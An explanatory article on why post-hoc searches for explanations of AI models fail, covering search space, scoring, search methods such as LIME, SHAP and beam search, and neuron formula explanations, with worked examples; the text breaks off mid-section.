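# Why post-hoc searches for explanations of AI models fail

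## What post-hoc explanation search is and where it can fail

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training or after an inference (one run of the model from input to output). For example, after a bank's model rejects a loan application, a second program might work out which entries on the form led to the rejection. Some explanation programs compute their answer from a fixed formula. Many others run an explanation search, which looks through a set of possible explanations for one that fits the model well.

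In post-hoc searches, people look for the words that drove a text classifier's decision, a logical formula that describes a neuron, the smallest change that would reverse a decision, the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction, or the circuit behind a language model's behaviour. They have also planned searches that run during training, asked language models to explain earlier answers, and tried to reconstruct past inferences from records. These searches often fail, for different reasons that call for different remedies.

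### Explaining afterwards or building to be readable

The alternative to post-hoc search is to build a model that people can understand without searching for an explanation. For example, people can explain a small decision tree's answer by reading the path from the root to that answer, which lists the tests that the tree applied. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two rival schools. One holds that people can explain only models designed to be explained, and the other that people can also explain black boxes, though it may be very hard. Both want faithful explanations, meaning ones that match what the model computed, whether or not they sound plausible.

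Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish models built to be readable from post-hoc explanation by whether the readable parts are used in the model's computation. In a model built to be readable they are, so changing one of them changes the output. A probe, a small classifier trained afterwards to detect a concept inside a network, is not part of that computation, so deleting it doesn't change how the network runs.

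*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a readable language model with eight billion parameters from Guide Labs. It has a layer of concepts just before its output, so the score for each candidate word is exactly a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The paper argues that post-hoc methods fail because ordinary training optimises only prediction and so never builds in the structure those methods try to recover. This is too sweeping as a general diagnosis, because a model can follow a short, exact rule that a standard search misses, and in that case a better search fixes the failure without retraining.

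Some models that seemed readable have also been misleading. Older language networks computed attention weights, which looked like a ready-made list of how much each word mattered. But a high weight on one position did not show that the word there was important, because the networks had already mixed information between words before applying the weights.

### The parts of a search

The search space is the set of all candidates that the chosen form of explanation allows. If an explanation can be any subset of the words in a 20-word sentence, there are 2²⁰ candidates, a little over a million. For language models, the candidates usually refer to parts of the text or of the network. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes as a single unit. A layer is one of the successive stages of computation in a neural network. An activation is a number that the network computes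 internally during inference.

The score measures how well a candidate explains the behaviour. Many scores use ablation, which means removing or replacing part of an input or network to see how the output changes. The budget is the computation allowed for one search, often counted in model runs. The record is whatever remains of the inference for later examination: inputs, outputs, activations, the model version, the seed that fixed its random choices, and any tool results.

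The space of candidate explanations and the score used to rank them together define the best explanation, regardless of how one searches for it. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) gives a formal definition of this kind for programs that predict missing facts in a database. It defines an explanation as a set of known facts that affects the prediction as much as possible while staying as small as possible.

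A search method looks for the explanation that scores best. Exhaustive search scores every candidate, so it always finds the best one, but it soon takes too much compute. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), which searches for important tokens, could identify the optimal explanation only for short texts, typically of ten tokens or fewer. Random search scores randomly chosen candidates until it reaches a set limit. Greedy search builds one candidate step by step, making the best-looking addition each time and never undoing it. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best partial candidates at every step. Local search starts from a complete candidate and moves to a similar one, such as one with a single word swapped, whenever that improves the score.

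### Three failures and two look-alikes

A search can fail because its method never reaches a good explanation, even though that explanation is in the search space and the score would rank it at the top. A larger budget or a different method would have helped. Researchers usually show that this happened by finding the better explanation in another way.

The space of possible explanations can also be unsearchable, meaning that no feasible method can find a good candidate or establish that there is none. A large space is not always unsearchable, because the structure of a problem sometimes lets a method rule out most candidates without examining them. A proof that the problem is NP-hard is stronger evidence. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of one. NP-hardness concerns only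 the worst case, though, and the cases that someone needs to explain may be easier.

The search can also fail because information needed to score the candidate explanations or tell them apart existed during the inference but has since been lost. Several candidates then fit the remaining record equally well, and more computation can't separate them.

A search can also end in a poor explanation because the method fails to meet its objective or because the space it searches contains no good explanation. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that methods which optimise an objective are not guaranteed to meet it, and that often nobody can guarantee that a satisfactory solution exists. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures the complexity of a model or an explanation by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that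 any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. For any limit on an explanation's length, there is therefore a minimum error that no search can get below. However, the inputs where the two differ may be few and may never matter, and Rao also shows that an explanation of the model's behaviour in one region can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole.

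The other look-alike is a score that rewards the wrong thing. Comprehensiveness, a common score for highlighted words, is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence after the highlighted words are removed. If confidence drops from 0.7 to 0.4, the highlights score 0.3. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) wrapped a classifier of film reviews in a program that detected texts with words removed and returned extreme confidences only for those texts. For one highlighting method, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and highlights on ordinary reviews stayed the same. With the wrapper, even words highlighted at random scored 0.65, higher than every method tested without it. A search could therefore maximise this score without explaining the model's predictions.

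Machine translation research has separated search failures from faults in the score unusually clearly. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation, and a search uses that probability as a score to look for the best one. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. By comparison, greedy search missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of 2,169 sentences, and beam search with ten partial candidates missed it for 57.7%. Exact search was feasible despite the enormous number of possible translations because each added word can only lower the probability, so the search could drop any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation contained no words. BLEU, a standard measure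 of translation quality, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search. The weaker searches had hidden the fault in the score because they often failed to find the translations that scored highest.

The same check works for explanations when the space of candidates is small enough to search completely. If the highest-scoring candidate is still a poor explanation, the problem lies in the space or the score, not the search method. Telling which one is at fault requires an independent test of faithfulness. If some low-scoring candidate does well on that test, the score is at fault.

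### One example, three ways to fail

Suppose a classifier receives 16 random bits and outputs the exclusive-or of three of them, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are on and 0 otherwise. An investigator has a long log of inputs and outputs, cannot run the classifier again, and wants to know which three bits matter. The search space is the 560 possible sets of three bits, and each set's score is how accurately its bits predict the output.

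The right three bits give 100% accuracy. Any set that lacks one of them gives 50%, because the missing bit is on half the time and reverses the answer whenever it is. Greedy search starts by scoring each bit alone. These scores differ only by chance fluctuations in the log, so its first pick is in effect random, and so is its second. It can identify the third bit only if the first two are both right, as they are in 3 of the 120 possible pairs. Greedy search therefore succeeds 2.5% of the time, while exhaustive search always succeeds.

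| Method | Sets of three it scores | Chance of finding the right set |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 560 | 100% |
| Beam search keeping ten candidates | about 130 | 23% |
| Random search with 100 different draws | 100 | 18% |
| Local search from one random start, swapping one bit | 40 | 7% |
| Greedy search | 14 | 2.5% |

When the score contains no hints, a method's chance of success is the share of the 560 sets that it scores, so beam search and local search lose their advantage over random drawing.

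Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, prove a general version of this for decision trees that grow greedily. They describe a chicken and egg problem in which each of two relevant bits shows no signal until the tree has split on the other. The number of examples greedy growth needs then rises exponentially with the number of input bits, while the number a full search over trees needs rises only logarithmically. Greedy growth does work, broadly, when the rule is a sum of terms that can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. With each bit written as +1 or −1, the rule x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition, because x₁ and x₂ each show a signal alone and x₃ shows one once the tree has split on them. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone, which is the exclusive-or, doesn't meet it, because its single term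 adds three new bits at once.

Examining variables three at a time can still flag irrelevant ones on real samples. In a test with a three-way exclusive-or, *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search* (2017) found all the relevant variables this way, whereas examining them one at a time was seriously misleading. But the search also flagged three of five nuisance variables as relevant.

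The failure depends on the record as much as on the method. If the investigator could run the classifier, 16 extra runs would be enough. They could take one input and flip its bits one at a time, and the output would change for exactly three of them.

The problem is much larger when 10 bits among 1,000 are relevant and the log is still the only evidence. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, so checking them one by one, at a billion per second, would take some eight million years. But exclusive-or is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, so each line of the log is a linear equation, with an unknown for each bit that equals 1 if the bit matters and 0 if it doesn't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, recovers the rule quickly once the log has enough varied examples.

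That shortcut fails if some of the logged outputs are wrong, because the equations then contradict one another. With k relevant bits among n, brute force takes time on the order of nᵏ. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that the best known method for the noisy problem still has an exponent proportional to k, though with a smaller constant. It is only conjectured that no fundamentally faster method exists. So the noisy version is unsearchable as far as anyone knows, and no stronger claim can be made about many other large spaces.

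A search can also fail because nobody kept the input. In the 16-bit example, an investigator might already know which three bits determine the output and want to explain why one past case produced a 1. Four settings of those bits produce a 1: any one of them on alone, or all three on. Each was equally likely, and each fits the output perfectly. No search can determine which bits, by being on, produced the 1 in that case, even though the investigator understands the classifier completely.

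### An explanation that exists and stays out of reach

Communicating an explanation to a person can also involve a search. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models this search using two networks of linked concepts. The explainer, who may be a machine, has a network of N_R concepts and shares N_K of them with the listener. To explain a concept that the listener lacks, the explainer must find a shared concept and show how it connects to the new one, trying one concept at each step.

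The assumptions are mostly generous:

- Every concept in the explainer's network links directly to every other, so there are no dead ends.
- Both sides receive a benefit B if the explanation succeeds and bear a cost at each step, so neither has a motive to hold back.
- The explainer can express every concept, and the listener receives it without distortion.
- The listener accepts any chain of links, however long.
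- Both know N_R. Neither knows N_K.

Under these conditions, the search amounts to drawing concepts at random without replacement, and the expected number of steps is N_R / (N_K + 1). With 300 concepts, the search takes about 27 steps on average if 10 are shared and 150 if only one is.

The two sides run out of time when a stopping rule ends the search. Each failure is evidence that the overlap is small, so the expected benefit of another step can fall, and it is rational to stop once that benefit no longer justifies the effort. If the two sides start out thinking every size of overlap is equally likely, the expected benefit is B/2 for the first step, about B/3 for the second and about B/4 for the third. If a step is worth taking only when its expected benefit exceeds a tenth of B, they will give up after eight failures, which happens about 76% of the time if 10 of the 300 concepts are in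 fact shared. In simulations, it helped if the two sides were fairly sure of the size of the overlap, since the expected benefit then rose for a while before it declined.

This is a missed candidate, with an intact record and a quite small search space. A search that continued would succeed within N_R − 1 steps, so the word "inevitable" in the title is stronger than the model supports. Truong and colleagues argue that real networks of knowledge are sparser than theirs, which would make explanation even harder. But their explainer draws concepts blindly, and a teacher who began by asking what the pupil already knows would do much better.

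## Finding the words that drove a text classifier's decision

A text classifier assigns a passage to a category, for example by marking a film review as positive or negative. A feature importance explanation lists the parts of the input, usually words or tokens, that mattered most to one such decision. If the text has d words and the explanation may list k of them, the search space is every set of k words from the text. A 20-word sentence contains 190 pairs of words, and a 120-word passage contains about 10¹⁶ sets of 12.

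The best-known methods for choosing the words date from 2016 and 2017. Researchers later compared them with simple searches given the same amount of computation, and found that they often did worse than drawing sets of words at random and keeping the best set.

### Two scores for a set of words

Researchers usually score a set of words by ablation, using comprehensiveness or a companion score, sufficiency. If f(x) is the classifier's confidence in its original answer, given the full text x, then:

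- sufficiency = f(x) − f(the chosen words alone)
- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(the text without the chosen words)

High comprehensiveness is good. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the chosen words alone preserve the classifier's confidence. Sufficiency falls below zero if removing the other words raises that confidence.

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that the review "It was never dull" is positive. The words "It" and "was" make no difference to the output. The confidence is 50% without "never" and "dull", 60% with only "never" of the two, and 5% with only "dull". Two-word explanations then have these scores:

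| Chosen words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "never" and "dull" | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| "never" and a filler word | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
| "dull" and a filler word | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| "It" and "was" | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |

Different explanations do best on the two scores. Keeping only "never" and "dull" preserves the classifier's answer, but removing "never" while keeping "dull" changes it the most.

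### How each method looks for the words

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the classifier near one text with a much simpler model. LIME makes many copies of the text, deletes random words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. In this model, each word adds a fixed amount to the confidence if present, and LIME chooses the amounts that minimise the weighted squared error. Finding the best linear model with only k words is intractable, so LIME picks k words with a standard shortcut for sparse regression and then fits the amounts for those words.

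Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a fault in a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. They also warned that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if a classifier is highly non-linear even near the text being explained.

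SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses the Shapley value from game theory. If words are added to an empty text one at a time, each word changes the classifier's confidence by some amount. A word's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Since n words have n! orders, practical programs have to approximate this average.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input number changes, and its value at the actual input can mislead. If the output climbs from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at 2 is zero, even though the input made all the difference. Integrated Gradients therefore starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as a text whose word vectors are all zero, and adds up the gradients along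 a straight line to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The contributions add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), and 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral. A network represents each word by many numbers, so the program sums their contributions to get the word's total.

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients each give every word its own score, and the explanation is the k words with the highest scores. None of them scores the set of words it returns. For "It was never dull", all three would give "never" +0.475 and "dull" −0.075, if LIME weighted every deletion equally and the confidence varied smoothly between the cases above. They would choose "never" alone or with a filler word, and miss the pair "never" and "dull", which preserves the full 90% confidence. As in the exclusive-or example, one word's contribution depends on another. With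 its usual weighting, LIME might still choose "dull", since deleting that word from the full sentence lowers the confidence.

Parallel local search, which Hase, Xie and Bansal introduced in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, scores whole sets of words instead. It runs ten local searches in parallel, each starting from a random set of k words and swapping one word at a time. The searches share a list of the sets already scored, so they never score the same set twice. Each search uses a tenth of the budget, and the best-scoring set across all ten becomes the explanation.

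### The test against random search

Hase and colleagues compared these methods on six collections of texts. For each collection, they trained ten copies of BERT, a language network from 2018, and explained the classifications of 500 test texts. Each method was allowed about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. LIME used 996 of them to fit its linear model and four to score the results. Random search used all 1,000 to score random sets.

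On sufficiency, LIME did worse than random search in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points on a scale where 100 is full confidence. The comparisons cover five collections, each with ordinary models and with models also trained on partly hidden texts. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, outperforming random search on three of the five collections with ordinary models and on four with the others. This fits the pattern in "It was never dull", where choosing words by their single-word numbers is poor for sufficiency but the best available choice for comprehensiveness.

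Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. The table gives results for ordinary models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of roughly 120 tokens, and on the 500 shortest test sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews.

| Method | BoolQ sufficiency (lower is better) | BoolQ comprehensiveness (higher is better) | SST-2 comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
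|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 20.8 | 16.8 | not reported |
| LIME | 2.2 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Random search | −0.6 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Parallel local search | −1.2 | 72.8 | 56.3 |
| Exhaustive search | not feasible | not feasible | 56.3 |

The SST-2 results show most clearly that LIME failed because it missed a better set of tokens. Exhaustive search found the best possible score, LIME fell almost four points short of it, and parallel local search came within 0.01. Random search also did well, because ten tokens contain only 252 sets of five and 1,000 draws cover nearly all of them. BoolQ has far too many sets to cover, and there local search scored 17 points higher than random search, though nobody knows how far it still was from the best set. On FEVER, a collection of longer texts, local search's score was still rising when the budget ran out.

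Searching does not guarantee a good explanation. A beam search that used gradients to guess which swaps would help scored 46.3 on BoolQ comprehensiveness, below both LIME and random search. This may be because such guesses are accurate only for small changes, and hiding a whole word is a large one.

The amount of computation available also affects which method does best. LIME fits one model and can read explanations of any length from it, while a search has to start again for each length. When Hase and colleagues made the searches divide 1,000 passes among four lengths, search methods beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME won eight. They suggest LIME when someone wants explanations of many lengths, has little computation to spare and cares most about comprehensiveness. Even with equal passes, running times differed. On the collection with the longest texts, LIME took 2.5 hours to produce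 500 explanations and parallel local search took five.

### Searching for the score itself

Zhou and Shah (2022) concluded in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that researchers who judge explanations by a computable score can search for the explanation that maximises it, so it's unclear why they need a separate theory of importance.

Their explanations rank all the words in a text instead of choosing k. To score a ranking, they delete the words one by one, from most to least important, and average the drop in confidence. They then add the words back in the same order, average how far the confidence still falls short of the original, and subtract that from the first average. The film reviews in their test averaged 19 words, which can be ordered in about 10¹⁷ ways. But the score is a sum with one term for each position, so the top of a ranking can be scored before the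 rest is chosen. Beam search can therefore build the ranking one word at a time, starting with the most important.

Beam search, which kept 100 partial rankings at each step, scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP, 0.481 for Integrated Gradients and 0.006 for a random order. It took 41 seconds per explanation. Greedy search, the simplest search, scored 0.697 in 0.56 seconds, about an eighth of the 4.75 seconds LIME took. Greedy search fails on the exclusive-or because no single bit shows a signal, but in film reviews many single words do.

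### Search-based explanation in 2026

These experiments are several years old and used small networks and short texts. Later work has applied their approach to units larger than words, which keeps the number of candidates down.

*Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions about intensive-care patients, such as whether a patient will die in hospital. Each candidate unit of evidence is either an hour of vital signs and lab results or a passage from a radiology report. A small trained network selects promising units, and a beam search adds them one at a time, keeping eight partial sets. A set's score rises with confidence in the original answer and closeness to the original probability, and falls slightly with each unit added.

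With one unit, the predicted probability differed from the full model's by 0.096 on average when the beam search chose the unit, compared with 0.123 for SHAP and 0.229 for LIME. With five units, SHAP and the beam search were nearly equal, at 0.039 and 0.040, and with ten SHAP had the smaller error. LIME's error remained much larger. Taking the five units that the small network rated highest, without any search, gave an error of 0.081, about twice that of the beam search. The search was therefore worth the computation compared with simple ranking and LIME, but it beat SHAP only when the explanation had to be very short.

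Nnamdi and colleagues also measured how close beam search came to the optimum where they could search exhaustively. They used AUROC, which measures how well a model's risk estimates separate patients who die from those who survive (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With three units, beam search reached 0.7706 and exhaustive search 0.7697. Beam search can score higher because neither search maximises AUROC directly. On a collection of computer-system faults, beam search scored 0.0071 lower than exhaustive search. With five units, there are more than a million sets per patient, so exhaustive search was not feasible.

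A failed search may be a sign that the model's prediction is wrong. When the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the search ran out of budget in 30.2% of cases, compared with 7.2% when it correctly predicted death. In a second collection, the rates were 7.3% and 0.3%.

In *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the candidates are regions of an image. Ordinary greedy search rescores every remaining region at each step, so the number of scores it computes grows with the square of the number of regions. PhaseWin scores all the regions once, accepts the best, and compares the others with it. It keeps rescoring a short list of promising regions, postpones the middling ones to the next round, and drops the weakest.

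On images that a standard classifier had labelled correctly, PhaseWin needed 872 model evaluations per explanation, compared with 1,736 for greedy search. Its insertion score, which is the average confidence as the regions appear in order of importance, was 0.799, compared with 0.824 for greedy search. For object detection with 100 regions, PhaseWin reduced the number of evaluations from 10,100 to 2,853, but the score also fell, from 0.546 to 0.514.

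These gaps are measured against greedy search rather than the optimum, because fifty regions have about 10¹⁵ subsets, too many to check. PhaseWin sometimes beat greedy search, so greedy search isn't always optimal. For objects that a detector had missed, PhaseWin scored 0.216 and greedy search scored 0.210.

Greedy search does have a famous guarantee for scores with diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds less the more items are already in the set. If such a score also never falls as items are added, greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. Gu and colleagues prove that the usual score for image regions has diminishing returns only in the trivial case where each region always adds the same amount. For a set S of regions, the score is

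F(S) = f(S) + f(all) − f(all except S)

Adding a region first raises F by exactly as much as adding it last. So if a region's gain can never grow as other regions are added, it can never shrink either. For a single set of words S, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is f(S) − f(all except S), which differs from F only by a constant. The greedy search over film reviews therefore lacks this guarantee too, however well it did in practice. PhaseWin has its own guarantee, but only under further assumptions, mainly that most of the score comes from a limited number of blocks of evidence.

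### Whether a better score means a better explanation

A search can find an explanation that scores better but is no more faithful. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from other researchers, in which a model decides whether a string of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to preserve the answer "more 8s", so a search for a small sufficient set returns one digit, even though the model counted all the digits. Hase and colleagues reply that the search worked correctly but had the wrong objective. They argue that anyone who wants to know which digits the model used should define "used" and search for that.

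A score may also drop after an edit because the network has never encountered such an input, as Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned. They could find no experimental test that separated this effect from a bad model or a bad explanation method, so they judged methods by mathematical requirements instead. Those requirements still leave room for disagreement. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

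Hase and colleagues argue that, for one trained model, the confidence clearly fell because the words were removed. The problem is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. When an input is unlike anything in training, the confidence also depends on the random numbers that training started from and on settings that the developers chose for other reasons.

The proposed remedy is counterfactual training. For every training text, the model also receives a copy with most tokens hidden, labeled with the same correct answer. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but made the models much more robust to missing words.

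Counterfactual training also lowered many of the explanation scores. With random search, comprehensiveness fell on every collection, by as much as 24 points. On one collection, sufficiency worsened by 17 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made the scores easier to optimise, because such inputs make it easier to find a set of words that sends the confidence to 0 or 1. On BoolQ, parallel local search's lead over LIME in comprehensiveness shrank from 20.8 points to 11.6. Local search still had the best score in nearly every comparison, so unfamiliar inputs don't fully explain the missed candidates, though they probably explain part of the margin. The comparison isn't perfect, because counterfactual training produces a different model.

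Zhou and Shah first tested their beam search on four other scores to look for signs that it had exploited its own. Beam search needed to remove the fewest words to change the classifier's answer, 25.2% of the text compared with 28.1% for LIME. LIME did slightly better when only the top word was removed, and clearly better on a score that compares the ranking with the effect of deleting each word separately. A random ranking came first on the fourth score, which reflects a problem with the score more than with the methods.

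Next they shuffled the rankings slightly. If beam search had relied on unusual combinations of words, its advantage should have largely disappeared. Its scores fell a little faster than other methods' on two measures, but they stayed the best even after heavy shuffling.

The most independent check came from Zhou and Shah, who gave the reviews random labels, added clues that matched the labels, and trained new classifiers. Nothing else in a review predicted its label, so an accurate classifier had to be using the clues. When the clue was a single word, LIME and beam search both ranked it first every time. When only the positive reviews had an added sentence, 92% of beam search's top-ranked words belonged to it, against 84% for LIME. When both classes had an added sentence, LIME led by 72% to 67%. When the clue consisted of altered common words throughout the text, SHAP led with 65%, against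 63% for LIME and 60% for beam search.

Zhou and Shah read these results as a defence of search, and the results do show that the optimised explanations contain some real information. But although beam search clearly led on the score it optimised, its results were mixed when the truth was known independently. Deleting words from a positive review doesn't turn it into a negative one, so a score based on deletions can miss evidence that distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones.

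### What an explanation reveals about the rest of the model

People often use an explanation of one decision to predict others. If the word "never" drove a positive verdict on one review, they may expect it to matter in similar reviews. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) proves that for complex models this inference can lack a sound basis, even when the program computes the explanation perfectly.

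The framework starts with every model the user believes they might be dealing with, for example any decision tree. Learning the model's answer for one case rules out some of these possibilities. An explanation is informative if it rules out enough of the rest that some pattern of answers on a finite random sample of other cases is no longer possible.

For gradients, the proof changes the model in a tiny region around the explained case. This can produce any desired gradient there while leaving the answers on all the sampled cases untouched. A gradient fully determines a linear function whose value at one point is known, but if the function may have minute wiggles, the gradient shows only the slope of one wiggle. The results assume numerical data in a table, with some probability of cases falling in every part of the space:

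| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on how steep it is, or any polynomial | a function with limits on both its steepness and how fast that changes, or a polynomial of limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | any decision tree, or any sum of trees that each use one feature | a decision tree of limited depth |
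| Anchor: a rule under which a stated share of cases get the same answer | any decision tree, if the rule has exceptions | a decision tree of limited depth, or any decision tree if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual: a changed input that gets a different answer | any decision tree, continuous function or differentiable function, if a closer such input might exist | a decision tree of limited depth, or any of the functions on the left if no closer such input exists |

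The gradients in the table are taken at a single input and are not Integrated Gradients. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work, so their theorems don't directly cover the experiments with BERT. They also ask what an explanation lets a user rule out with certainty, and an explanation that fails this test may still make some models less likely than others. They accept that such explanations can help with debugging, as LIME did with the posts about atheism.

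These results already assume exact gradients and SHAP values, so a better search would not change the results. For anchors and counterfactuals, however, whether the explanation is informative depends on the quality of the search. If an anchor's rule has no exceptions, the user knows the model's answer for every input the rule covers, and if a counterfactual is the closest input with a different answer, every input nearer to the original must get the same answer as the original. A heuristic search may find the same rule or input, but without proof that the rule has no exceptions or that no closer counterfactual exists, the user cannot be certain how the model answers on those other inputs. Such proofs can require a lot of computation, and finding the smallest set of features that guarantees an answer is computationally hard in general.

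## Describing a neuron with a logical formula

An explanation can also describe one part of a network across many inputs, instead of a single decision. In a convolutional network, which is widely used for images, each neuron applies the same small filter across the whole image, producing a map with one activation for each region. A compositional explanation uses a logical formula, such as "(cat OR car) AND white", to describe where those activations are highest.

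*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced the method and used beam search to find the formulas. Nobody knew how far these formulas fell short of the best ones until *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced a way to compute the best ones.

### Scoring a formula by overlap

The method needs a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, colours and scenes, and a scene such as "dining room" covers the whole image. The program enlarges the neuron's activation map to the size of the image and counts the neuron as firing at a pixel if the activation there is among the top 0.5% in the collection. It then scores each formula by intersection over union (IoU):

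IoU = (pixels where the neuron fires and the formula holds) / (pixels where at least one of these is true)

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. Suppose the collection is one image of 16 pixels, and the only concepts are "cat", "car" and "white". Two pixels show a white cat, two a white car, three a dark cat, three a dark car and six a white background. The neuron fires only on the white cat and the white car.

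| Formula | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| white | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| cat OR car | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| cat AND white | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| (cat AND white) OR car | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| (cat OR car) AND white | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why scores simpler than IoU don't work. It considers a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One simple score takes the pictures that make the neuron fire and measures what share of them show the concept. "Animal" then scores as high as "pet", because every pet is an animal. Another takes the pictures that show the concept and measures what share of them make the neuron fire. "Dog" then scores as high as "pet", because the neuron fires on both dogs. IoU ranks "pet" highest, with a score of 1, compared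 with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

Real neurons score far lower than these. Mu and Andreas explained the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula reached 0.17 and showed that the neuron responded to sports fields other than football fields.

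### Why researchers turned to beam search

Programs build these formulas by starting with one concept and attaching others one at a time with OR, AND or AND NOT, using each concept at most once. With C concepts, c connectives and a maximum length of n, the number of formulas is

Σₖ₌₁ⁿ cᵏ⁻¹ × C(C − 1)…(C − k + 1)

With 1,198 concepts, three connectives and a maximum length of three, the possible formulas include 1,198 single concepts, 4.3 million pairs and 15.4 billion triples. These counts include reorderings such as "cat OR car" and "car OR cat", but removing them would still leave billions. A program also has to compare each formula with the neuron's activations location by location. La Rosa and Gilpin put the total at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations in Mu and Andreas's setting.

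Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, keeping the ten best formulas at each step, and later researchers also used beam search. With 1,198 concepts and a beam of five, the search scores 53,775 formulas, about one in every 290,000 possible formulas.

In the 16-pixel image, a beam search that keeps two formulas misses the perfect one. It keeps "cat AND white" and "car AND white", which each score 0.50, and drops "cat OR car", which scores 0.40. The perfect formula can only be built from "cat OR car", so the highest score the search can still reach is 0.57, with "(cat AND white) OR car" or the same formula with cat and car swapped.

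*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) sped up beam search by estimating the highest IoU each candidate formula could have and skipping those that could not enter the beam. The search scored 129 formulas per neuron on average instead of 39,656, and took under two minutes instead of more than an hour. But it still considered only extensions of formulas in the beam, so it returned the same explanations as the slower search.

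### Ruling out formulas without scoring them

Adding a concept to a formula can raise its score, unlike adding a word in Stahlberg and Byrne's translation search. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore calculate a ceiling for each partial formula, an IoU that no extension of it can exceed.

Suppose a neuron fires at 1,000 pixels. A two-concept formula covers 100 of them and 500 pixels where the neuron doesn't fire. The search can add one more concept, but no concept in the list covers more than 200 of those 1,000 pixels.

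- With OR, the overlap can grow to at most 300. OR never removes pixels, so the union is at least 1,500, and the ceiling is 0.20.
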